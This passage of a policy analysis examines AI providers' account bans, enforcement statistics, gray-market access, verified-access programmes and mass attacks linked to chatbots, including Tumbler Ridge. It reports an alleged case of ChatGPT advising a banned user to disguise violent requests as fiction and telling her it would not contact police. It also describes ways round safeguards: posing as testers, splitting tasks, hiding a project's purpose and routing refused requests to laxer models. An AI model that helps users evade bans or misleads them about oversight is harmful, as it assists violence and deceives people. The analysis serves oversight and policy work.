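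The reporting duty could help even when a chatbot's safeguards act only after it has written a plan, because the police may still have days or weeks to prevent the attack. Besides GAO's tests, the case for such a duty is supported by a Canadian school shooting. OpenAI had banned a suspect's account without alerting the police, according to beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, a repost of CCDH's summary.

But a company can report only what it recognises, so if it thought most of GAO's conversations were harmless, it would have had little to report. Asking how explosives work is not usually a crime, so Congress would also have to decide how much suspicion is enough to require a report. Companies that feared a penalty for not reporting might send the police dark jokes and crime fiction, and officers would then struggle to find the few reports that mattered.

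GAO's experience most strongly supports the third proposal. Six months passed between the tests and their publication, and by then every company could say that its product had changed. Regular covert tests would make that reply much less useful, because investigators could check the new version too. They would also give companies a reason to improve safeguards that authorised testers rarely test, such as how quickly staff respond to a suspicious account.

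## What providers report about closing accounts

Only the providers know how quickly they respond to a suspicious account, and they publish just part of what they know. Anthropic reports how many accounts it bans in each half-year. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish threat reports describing selected cases of misuse that they found and stopped.

### Eleven million banned accounts

*System Trust and Reporting* (2026), Anthropic's page of enforcement figures, reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous half-year. The older figures in the table come from the page's January 2026 and August 2025 editions and from *Platform Security* (2025), the page's original title.

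| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed on appeal | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic does not explain the jump or break the total down by reason, so readers can't tell how many of these account holders sought help with a weapon. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, a help page, lists opening an account from an unsupported location as one reason for a ban. The total may therefore include students who wanted help with homework in a country Anthropic doesn't serve, as well as people who asked for a nerve agent.

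The rows may not measure the same thing. In 2025 Anthropic said it banned accounts for violating its usage policy, but on its 2026 pages it also cited its terms of service and its policy on supported regions. Some of the increase probably comes from Anthropic's efforts against resellers, but the campaigns it has described involved tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, far short of ten million.

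Providers can produce more detailed figures when they have to. American law requires them to report child sexual abuse material. Anthropic made 15,079 such reports in the first half of 2026 and sorts them by how it found the material. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports for the same period, along with 794 government requests for user data. Those requests came from the authorities, so they don't show how often OpenAI alerted the police on its own initiative. Neither company's headline figures include a category for weapons or violence.

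The closest thing to a breakdown is *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It includes only accounts with enough detail to classify, so it covers only a subset of the hacking bans. The median user had used Claude for 16 distinct attack techniques, which suggests that many of these people got a lot of help before they were banned. The share of users rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second, though the researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

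Even a complete breakdown of closed accounts would not show how much harm the closures prevented, because some accounts may belong to harmless users and others may be closed too late. The count also leaves out everyone the provider missed, and it can rise because enforcement is failing. If one person opens 20 accounts and loses them all, the total rises by 20, but a provider that recognised that person at the second sign-up would report far fewer bans.

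Providers' reports would be more informative if they showed, for each type of violation, how long it took to close an account after the first forbidden request, how many forbidden answers the user had received by then, and how many users came back.

Appeals give some idea of how many bans are mistaken. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, and the success rate for appeals more than tripled. Its reviewers may have become more generous, or its detection may have become less accurate. The true number of mistaken bans could be much higher, because some people open a new account or switch to a competitor instead of appealing. On 5 July 2026, OpenAI suspended many accounts. A representative called this a "mass suspension event" in the user forum thread *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, and OpenAI later reported the problem as resolved.

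### An espionage campaign and a rocket programme

The threat reports give more detail about what happens before and after a ban. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group backed by the Chinese state. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful.

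People chose the targets and approved the main steps, but Claude carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. To get past its training, the operators posed as employees of security firms testing defences. Their software also divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or made them up, so the operators had to check its results.

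The group was eventually detected because its activity was so persistent. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and alerted the authorities and some of the affected organisations. It then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

The bans ended the group's known use of Claude, but by then it had already stolen data. Anthropic also found evidence that the group had given other teams its access to some victims' systems, and banning Claude accounts could not undo that. The monitoring may have helped more than the bans, because it let Anthropic warn victims who might not have known about the break-ins.

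A later case falls under the ban on weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the group got others through by hiding what the software was for and splitting the work across sessions. The group then test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

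Anthropic banned the accounts and shared what it knew with governments and companies. But the group had already built simulation software that runs without Claude. The usage policy had prohibited this work from the first request, but the prohibition had no effect until Anthropic's investigators noticed what the group was doing.

The same report describes a researcher in a country Anthropic doesn't serve who spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The policy on supported regions didn't stop the researcher from exchanging thousands of messages with Claude, but Anthropic's biology classifiers limited how useful those messages were. They blocked this work on the stronger models, so the researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are among the weakest. Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical.

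OpenAI has also seen users come back. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that OpenAI had disrupted and reported since February 2024, mostly for scams, hacking, propaganda and surveillance. One of them, a probably Russian propaganda operation that OpenAI had caught before, returned to ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) found that some groups use different AI models at different stages of their work, so a ban by one company may interrupt only part of the operation.

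These are all cases that a provider found and chose to publish. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that the most capable attackers may deliberately go elsewhere. The reports are therefore good evidence that serious misuse gets past the safeguards, but they can't show how often.

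### Resold access

In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. In the proposed research, a military institute would have made a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. When Anthropic investigated, it found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Claude is not available.

The platform disguised its location by sending traffic through computers in the United States. It also used a service with zero data retention, which means nobody stores the requests and answers. Providers offer this to businesses with confidential data, but here it kept reviewers from seeing the content. The developers got more access through unofficial resellers and accounts under invented names.

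Anthropic banned every account it could connect to the platform, helped take down the relay networks, and told the authorities and other AI companies. The operator returned within days. Within weeks the developers were using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. They also changed the platform so that requests Claude would probably refuse went to more permissive models from other companies.

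Anthropic does not claim that these scientists meant any harm, and the same research could help with vaccines. But the case is a fair test of how well bans work against people with a strong reason to return. Anthropic knew what to look for and had help from other companies, yet it kept the operator out for only a few days.

The largest networks of fraudulent accounts are used instead for distillation, which means training a weaker model on the output of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The companies got access through commercial proxy services that resell Claude. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced each account that Anthropic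 closed.

According to Anthropic, people affiliated with Alibaba ran a still larger operation, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, these users quickly moved their traffic to a second pool.

Anthropic could detect these campaigns partly because thousands of accounts were sending very similar requests. A person who buys access from the same proxy and asks a few questions about a weapon leaves no such pattern. The proxy also mixes many people's requests together, and one account that Anthropic examined was relaying messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers. Monitoring a user across conversations is the natural defence against splitting up a task, but on that account it would have combined the activity of all those customers.

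A would-be attacker doesn't need the skill to build any of this. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes a trade with specialist sellers, including account farms, services that supply phone numbers for sign-up checks, and brokers who create false identities. The software developer Willison (2026) explains that resellers can undercut official prices by abusing free trials, relaying requests through companies' unprotected support chatbots, and sometimes paying with stolen cards. Most customers probably want cheap access or live where the service isn't offered, but they sustain a market that an attacker can use too. Stolen keys, like those in Microsoft's Storm-2139 lawsuit, are another source of access.

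By November 2026 this trade had become a concern for national security agencies. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the country on computer security, published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents. The agency attributed their low cost largely to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

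Account bans work badly against both sources, because a reseller's customer has no account with the provider to lose and someone who runs an open-weight model doesn't need one. The agency did not say how many attackers used each source, so we can't tell from its notice how much a crackdown on resellers would achieve. The agency did say that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that ordinary good security would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Martin reports that the hacking software is also noisy, which makes it easy to detect. So potential victims of hacking can protect themselves even when bans fail, which is much harder for potential victims of a biological weapon.

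### What a second account is worth

A simple model illustrates how much the effect of closing accounts depends on whether users return. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from any provider's data. Suppose a user keeps asking for forbidden help, and each attempt has one of three results. With probability p, the user gets the answer. With probability d, the provider closes the account before the user gets it. Otherwise the attempt fails, the account stays open and the user tries again.

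Failed attempts only postpone the outcome, so the question is whether success or closure comes first. The chance that success comes first is:

p / (p + d)

If p is 1% and d is 9%, the chance of success is 10%. Without account closures, d would be zero, and a user who never gave up would be certain to succeed eventually. Closing accounts therefore greatly reduces the chance of success for someone who has only one account.

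With two accounts, the chance that both attempts to beat the ban fail is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the user has a 19% chance of success. That chance rises to about 65% with ten accounts and to 90% with 22.

Better safeguards help, but they don't solve this problem. If the provider halved p or doubled d, the chance of success with one account would fall to about 5%, but with ten accounts it would still be about 42%. If the provider instead left p and d unchanged but recognised half of all returning users when they signed up, and those users then gave up, someone with an unlimited supply of accounts would have only about an 18% chance of success.

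Closing an account does little to stop someone determined to misuse the service unless the provider recognises them when they return. That is hard even when the police know the person's name, as in the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in Canada, where the suspect had a second ChatGPT account.

In the model, p and d are constant and every attempt is independent, but these assumptions do not always hold in real cases. A user who finds a jailbreak with one account can use it again with the next, which raises p, while a provider that spots the jailbreak can fix it, which lowers p. A returning user who pays with the same card is easier to catch. The recognised users in the last example give up, but a real one might try another identity.

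The model also assumes that one answer is enough, but multiple accounts weaken bans against long projects too. If the user needed three separate answers, the chance of getting them all would be 0.1% with one account and about 11% with ten, because the user keeps the answers from closed accounts.

A strong classifier changes the result more than any other factor here. In the last of Anthropic's bounties, testers needed roughly 3,400 attempts for one serious jailbreak. If p were 1 in 3,400 and d were still 9%, the chance of success would be about 0.3% with one account and 3% with ten. Nobody outside the companies knows the real value of d.

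### Checking who the user is

Providers can make a second account harder to get by asking for proof of identity. Anthropic now does this when it sees signs of resale or of access from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. Verified access uses the same kind of check, but customers who pass it get looser safeguards.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is for people who defend computer systems, and Guru and colleagues say it covers riskier dual-use work. They describe ransomware development and mass data theft separately, as activities that Anthropic's most capable models block. In the life sciences, approved organisations can use Claude Mythos instead of the more restricted Fable.

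OpenAI has a similar arrangement for cybersecurity. *The AI cyber wars are hotting up*, from the British accountancy body ICAEW, reports that OpenAI gives organisations, including UK banks, access to a specialist model called GPT-5.5 Cyber.

The case for verified access is strongest in biology, where a request's purpose is often hard to tell from its wording. Anthropic describes researchers who used Claude to redesign toxins, some of which could become either painkillers or poisons. Its classifier let most of this work through by design, because it targets help with known mass-casualty weapons. A classifier strict enough to block the work would also have blocked the search for painkillers. Anthropic concluded that "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities" is through programmes for trusted users.

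But confirming who people are doesn't establish what they intend. Many of the users in Anthropic's biology cases were working scientists, some at state-backed institutions, who might have passed a credentials check if they had lived in a supported country. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic research or defensive. An honest scientist in such a programme could pass an interview about their intentions. The provider would also have to judge the institution and keep monitoring what verified customers do.

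That monitoring reduces privacy. Anthropic considers some data retention necessary for detecting misuse, so a laboratory that wants the looser safeguards may have to let the company store its unpublished research. Some universities and drug companies will find that hard to accept. Individuals have to hand over identity documents, and a provider that collects many of them attracts thieves. Identity checks also create demand for other people's identities. According to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, parts of the trade exploit people who supply biometric data.

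Verified access also favours people with a well-known employer. A bank's security team can easily show what it does, but a self-taught researcher who looks for flaws in their spare time may have little to show except past work. People in unsupported countries can't qualify at all, even though most of them want nothing dangerous. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity connected to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

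Anthropic found that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its special programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and it has tightened the checks on all three. A provider that loosens its safeguards for verified users has to check those users much more strictly than it would for a student discount.

If the checks are good, a ban is harder to get around inside the programme than outside it. A banned biologist can get a new email address in a minute but will struggle to get a new employer and publication record. Someone planning an attack can avoid the checks by using the public version under a false name instead of applying. The provider then has to rely on the public version's classifiers, which it can make stricter if most legitimate specialists have moved to the verified version.

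## Attackers who used chatbots

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, after many conversations about violence with ChatGPT. OpenAI had closed her account eight months earlier for breaking its rules on violence. There is no public evidence that OpenAI acted before three other recent attacks.

### The account OpenAI closed

The best source for OpenAI's own decisions is O'Leary (2026), a letter that the company's vice-president of global policy sent to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February. In June 2025 an automated system detected the account, and human reviewers examined it to decide whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether OpenAI should tell the police. OpenAI closed the account for a violation but did not report it, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold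 for a referral.

O'Leary doesn't describe the conversations. According to Mother Jones (2026), whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, the user had described scenarios involving gun violence. A group of employees debated whether to notify the police, and company leaders decided against it. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) quotes a lawsuit alleging that the system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". An automated label is only a category, though, and a reviewer who reads the conversation may reasonably disagree with it.

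Eight months later, the user shot and killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then killed five pupils and an education assistant at the local secondary school. She wounded 27 people before killing herself, according to ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026). The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted it after the attack, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

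Up to the closure of the account, OpenAI's enforcement worked much as its policy describes.

### The second account

OpenAI also had a system for recognising people who return after a ban for violence. O'Leary acknowledges that the attacker had a second account, which the company found only after the police released her name. It then gave the account to the police. Closing her first account may have made OpenAI's position worse, because a user it knew to be worrying carried on under an account it hadn't connected with her.

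A threat assessment specialist told Mother Jones that people often "work around an account ban and keep going". In a recent case, a person got around a ban, used a chatbot to write threatening material, and sent it to victims from at least ten email accounts.

Most of what is known about how the Tumbler Ridge attacker used her second account comes from an amended complaint filed on 8 December 2026 by the plaintiffs suing OpenAI. They allege that she told ChatGPT that OpenAI had closed her earlier account over violent content, and that the chatbot advised her to disguise violent requests as fiction. ABC News reports that the plaintiffs also allege she went on discussing mass murder with ChatGPT for months and received advice about weapons.

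If the allegation is true, ChatGPT helped a user break OpenAI's rule against circumvention. The user had also explicitly admitted to ban evasion. A provider can struggle to match a new name and email address to an old account, but software could easily search for users who say they were banned for violence.

The plaintiffs also quote ChatGPT as assuring the attacker that it would not call the police (Johnson, 2026, *‘Barbie with a body count’*, CTV News). She allegedly discussed several possible targets and told the chatbot that she had access to firearms. The assurance was misleading because, although the chatbot cannot report conversations, OpenAI's staff can read flagged ones and report them. A policy of reporting users to the police deters only those who know about it, and ChatGPT allegedly told this user that nobody would find out.

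OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports the company's count of more than 1,800 refusals and more than 500 suggestions that the user seek professional help. These numbers are compatible with the allegations, because a chatbot can refuse hundreds of requests and still give harmful answers to other requests, as GAO's covert tests showed.

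The refusals also weaken OpenAI's defence in one respect. Even spread over 500 days, 1,800 refusals would average more than three a day. If many of them came after June 2025, OpenAI had steady evidence that someone should review the second account, but a filter that judges each request separately would count each refusal as a success.

The plaintiffs claim that updates to ChatGPT in autumn 2025 made violent content easier for the attacker to get. OpenAI disputes this, saying that the attacker complained about the new model after a run of safe answers and announced that she would use other AI tools, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's court filing.

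This is some evidence that better safeguards can deter a persistent user. But if she did move to other tools, protection depended on another company's safeguards instead of OpenAI's. She also hadn't stopped using ChatGPT completely, since the complaint describes a conversation about school shootings on the day of the attack.

Both sides have chosen their excerpts, so neither account can replace the full logs. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the conversations secret (Faisal, 2026, *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*). She allowed narrow redactions that the plaintiffs themselves had requested, including of tactical advice and instructions for making weapons. IT之家 reports that the dispute concerned the passages in the court papers, so outsiders may still be unable to see what came before and after a quoted answer.

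### Whether OpenAI had a duty to warn

Families sued OpenAI on 29 April 2026, alleging that it was negligent not to report the flagged account (Michigan Public, *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT*, 2026). At least one victim's lawsuit was already under way, according to Mother Jones. In September, 30 more plaintiffs brought the number of claims to 37 (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). They include teachers, students and a principal who were at the school (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026).

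British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later that month. The province wants damages to help pay for its recovery, including a replacement school, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence (Bot Mutiny, *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*, 2026). British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the attacker's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026).

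In the most damaging allegation, the plaintiffs say that in June 2025 OpenAI's leaders rejected two recommendations to refer the account to Canadian police (EconoTimes, *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). The employees who allegedly urged a report were a specialised team with experience in threat assessment and counterterrorism, according to ABC News. British Columbia alleges that Altman was among those who overruled the safety staff, citing whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*.

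The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI didn't report to the police because doing so would have meant handing over logs that exposed the company to enormous liability. That motive is their inference, and OpenAI instead cites its threshold for reporting. Altman apologised in April for the failure to alert the police, but his apology doesn't settle whether the law required a warning.

*OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI filed dozens of motions in September to dismiss lawsuits by victims of the shooting. In the version of its argument that became public on 7 December, the company denies having the special duty that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. The court has not yet ruled.

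The comparison with a therapist has some force, but a therapist has met the patient, knows their name and is trained to judge whether they mean what they say. OpenAI has text from one of hundreds of millions of users, many of whom write fiction or say things they don't mean. It may not know who the user is, and a user who threatens "a school" has not identified a victim.

But these difficulties were smaller in this case than in most. If the plaintiffs are right, trained people had read the conversations and recommended a report, and the user had identified herself as a teenager in Tumbler Ridge. The town has about 2,400 residents, so police could probably have found her without much trouble.

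If a company has to report only what its reviewers notice, a legal duty to report could also encourage it to review less to reduce its liability. Banks face a similar temptation with money laundering. A reporting rule works much better if the law also requires the company to look for what it must report.

### New referral rules and Canada's response

OpenAI had begun revising its referral rules before the attack. Mother Jones quotes a policy summary from August 2025 that allowed staff to refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary says the company later consulted experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement and made its criteria more flexible, so that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred. Under the new rules, OpenAI would refer the account it closed in June 2025.

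The company had little choice but to say this two weeks after the shooting. A better measure of the change would be how many accounts OpenAI refers to the police now compared with a year earlier, and what the police found when they followed up. OpenAI declined to answer Mother Jones's written questions about how it handles such cases.

O'Leary also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of repeat offenders, and periodic reviews of the thresholds that trigger the automated system. Detecting repeat offenders matters most for the ban itself, because a banned user can open another account. A referral can still lead to help or an arrest if that happens.

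Canadian ministers had called OpenAI to Ottawa on 24 February and told it they were disappointed. CP24, a Toronto news channel, reports that Solomon said the government was considering all options as it developed measures on online harms. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, argued that companies can't be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds and asked for a national minimum.

In late May 2026, Canada still had no law requiring AI companies to report dangerous conversations. Giansante (2026), in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*, compared these companies with banks and health professionals, which do have reporting duties. Solomon and Altman had discussed a system in which Canadian experts would assess flagged conversations and decide whether the police should be told.

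The chambers of commerce in Tumbler Ridge and the nearby city of Prince George wanted a ban on AI tools for children under 16. Giansante objects that an age limit would not specify what companies should do when they detect an alarming conversation. The ban also would not have covered this attacker, who was 17 when OpenAI closed her account.

### Las Vegas, Florida State University and Finland

The other three attackers also used ChatGPT. In January 2025 a military veteran blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, killing only himself. He had asked ChatGPT about explosives and about evading surveillance. By OpenAI's account, the chatbot gave him publicly available information along with warnings against harmful or illegal activities, a safeguard he could ignore.

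In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Florida's attorney general says the alleged attacker had asked ChatGPT about guns, ammunition and the busiest times on campus (Bond, 2026, *OpenAI is under scrutiny after two mass shooters used ChatGPT*). He asked a last question about a weapon roughly three minutes before the shooting. Mother Jones (2026) later obtained the chat logs and found that he had been lonely and suicidal in the preceding months.

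Many of the alleged attacker's questions could have come from an ordinary gun owner or a student. Someone who read the whole history, which also included questions about what happens to school shooters in court, would have had more reason to worry. Bond notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its systems had flagged the account. The company identified the account after the shooting and gave the information to the police.

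Florida opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April 2026. The widow of one of the victims of the Florida State University shooting is also suing the company. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her case, arguing that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. She replied that the constitutional right to free speech doesn't protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

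In May 2025 a teenage boy stabbed three 14-year-old girls at his school in Finland. He had used ChatGPT for nearly four months to prepare, according to court documents reported by CNN and cited by Mother Jones. Finnish authorities counted hundreds of queries, including some about stabbing, hiding evidence and mass killings. OpenAI has not commented publicly on the case.

None of the accounts of the Las Vegas, Florida and Finland attacks describes a jailbreak. The Las Vegas and Florida attackers seem to have got their answers just by asking, and the same may be true in Finland, though a short news summary could easily leave out a refusal. Tumbler Ridge is therefore the only one of the four cases with detailed allegations of circumvention. In the other three, the more obvious weakness is that nobody is known to have noticed months of worrying questions, or a few very worrying ones, until someone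 was hurt.

None of the four attackers used a CBRN weapon either, so their questions fell outside the subjects with the strongest safeguards.

Investigators have established more about what the attackers asked than about how much the answers contributed to the attacks. A specialist who spoke to Mother Jones cautioned that individual cases don't prove the technology alone can cause violence, because attackers usually have several motives and influences. Others thought chatbots speed up violent thinking. Andrea Ringrose, a threat assessment practitioner in Vancouver, described vulnerable people looking for validation who can now put together, in minutes, a plan they could not have made on their own.

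If Ringrose is right, refusing technical questions addresses only part of the problem. A chatbot could withhold every fact about weapons and still spend months agreeing with someone who wants to hurt people. Bans on weapons development don't directly cover that, so providers have to rely on their broader rules against promoting violence and on how they train the model to respond to distress.

### How many false alarms to accept

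Before an attack, the provider has to pick out the attackers from a huge number of people who will never hurt anyone. Earlier reporting looks attractive in all four cases because everyone now knows who the attackers were.

If a chatbot has 100 million users and one in a million is planning violence, there are 100 planners. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 90 planners and about 100,000 other people. A flagged user would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a planner, even though the detector classifies 99.9% of users correctly.

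Planners are so rare that false alarms would far outnumber real cases. A detector that caught all 100 planners would add only ten real cases, while one with a tenth of the false-alarm rate would spare about 90,000 people from being wrongly flagged. ChatGPT has more than 800 million users, so at the same rates it would produce about 800,000 false alarms.

Human review helps a great deal. Reading 100,000 flags at ten minutes each would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for eight people, which a large company can easily afford. The table uses invented error rates to compare three rules. Under the second, reviewers forward nine in ten of the flagged planners and one in 100 of the false alarms. Under the third, they forward only flags that show a credible and imminent threat, which covers three in ten of the planners and one in 10,000 of the false alarms.

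| Rule for telling the police | Planners reported | Other people reported | Share of reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report every automated flag | 90 | about 100,000 | 0.09% |
| Report cases that worry a trained reviewer | 81 | about 1,000 | 7.5% |
| Report only credible and imminent threats | 27 | about 10 | 73% |

The strictest rule produces the fewest mistaken reports, but it leaves 73 of the 100 planners unreported. Suppose also that every planner would otherwise attack and that police can stop one in five of those they hear about. Moving from the strictest rule to the middle one would then prevent about 11 more attacks, with roughly 90 more mistaken reports for each attack prevented. Reporting every flag as well would prevent about two more, with 55,000 more mistaken reports for each.

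Most planners probably never attack, so the real number of wrong reports per attack would be higher. But the difference between the two steps is so large that it would remain under quite different guesses. Relaxing the requirement that a threat be imminent can be reasonable even if more than nine in ten reports are wrong, but sending automated flags straight to the police is not reasonable.

The calculation also weakens one possible defence of OpenAI's decision in June 2025 not to report the account. By then the account was no longer just one of 100,000 flags, because reviewers had read the conversations. If the plaintiffs are right, specialists had also identified it as a case for the police, and it would have qualified under the middle rule. How strong the case looked at the time also depends on how many similar accounts OpenAI had closed whose owners never hurt anyone, and the company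 hasn't published that number.

A mistaken report to the police can do harm. OpenAI has cited the distress that police involvement can cause people and their families. Armed officers at the door can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. Michael German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms, and that police have also failed to respond properly to good reports.

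Review invades privacy even if nobody calls the police, because staff in the example would read the conversations of about 100,000 innocent people. Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of private chats without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. People who expect strangers to read their darkest thoughts may stop describing them to the chatbot, which would then no longer suggest that they seek help.

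Under its August 2025 policy, OpenAI tried to protect some of its users' privacy by not referring cases of self-harm to the police. This is sensible for most suicidal users, who are no danger to anyone else. But many mass shooters are suicidal, so reviewers can't treat the risk of self-harm and the risk to others as entirely separate.

Business accounts get even more privacy. More than nine million people use ChatGPT through corporate plans, which keep their conversations from OpenAI except in unusual circumstances. An industry source called this a blind spot. One threat assessment specialist told Mother Jones that of about half a dozen recent cases involving chatbots, most concerned possible violence in corporate workplaces.

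Combining the provider's information with what other people know may be the best way to reduce false alarms. Suppose police already have a list of 1,000 people, perhaps based on earlier threats and guns in the home, and one of them is planning violence. The same detector would have a 90% chance of flagging that person and would also flag, on average, one of the other 999. About 47% of flags would then be correct.

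A provider rarely has this background, and police can't check it against a chat they don't know about. Threat assessment teams, which bring together mental health and police expertise, collect such information before anyone decides how to intervene. It would be better to send most worrying chats to these teams first, rather than to patrol officers. The Canadian proposal to have outside experts assess flagged conversations would be a step toward this if the experts could also learn something about the person.

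### Attacks that never happened

Police in Tumbler Ridge had already dealt with the attacker, and had once taken guns from her home and later returned them. She also had a history of involuntary hospitalisation. A report from OpenAI in June 2025 might have led officers to see the danger, or, like the earlier warnings, it might not have been enough.

It is just as hard to say what she would have done without ChatGPT. American prosecutors have charged a Washington State resident with conspiracy in the attack, alleging that this person advised her for months and agreed to livestream the shooting. If that is true, she also had help and encouragement from a human. The chatbot could still have made the attack more likely or more deadly, but the logs alone aren't enough to separate its influence from the other person's.

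OpenAI usually answers that its chatbot gave people information they could have found elsewhere. That doesn't settle whether the chatbot made a difference either. An attacker who could have found a fact elsewhere might not have looked for it, or might have given up halfway. But someone who spent months preparing might have found everything with a search engine.

The safeguards' successes are much harder to see than their failures. Police and journalists examine a chat history after an attack, so in every case in this section the safeguards failed or nobody used them. No court record exists when a teenager asks about weapons, gets a refusal and loses interest, or when someone reads the usage policy and decides not to ask. There is usually no record either when police quietly visit someone after a referral. These four attacks therefore can't show how many attacks bans and refusals prevent,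 if any.

Providers' records could reduce the uncertainty. If providers gave independent researchers a list of every account they had closed or referred for violence, and police matched it against later arrests, the researchers could work out how often a closed account came before an attack. They could also compare people a provider reported with similar people it only banned. That comparison would still miss anyone who gave a false name and never came to police attention.

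## Models anyone can download

Account closures leave records only when a provider runs the model. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer receives no logs, and the user can remove the model's trained refusals. If they do, the written ban in the licence is almost the only safeguard left.

### Four licences

Meta's licence for Llama 4, reproduced in *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* (2025), makes the use policy part of the contract. People accept the licence by clicking a button or using the model. To download the model from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, they must first give their full legal name, date of birth and organisation. This gives Meta a record of who asked for the model but not of what they do with it. Someone planning a crime could give a false name or get a copy from another user.

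If a user breaks any term, including the bans on developing weapons and removing safeguards, Meta may terminate the licence. The user must then delete the model and stop using it, which is the stated penalty even for making a chemical weapon. The user must also cover Meta's losses if someone else sues the company over what the user did with the model, but this protects Meta only if the user can pay. Meta lists an email address for reporting violations, probably because it has few other ways of hearing about them.

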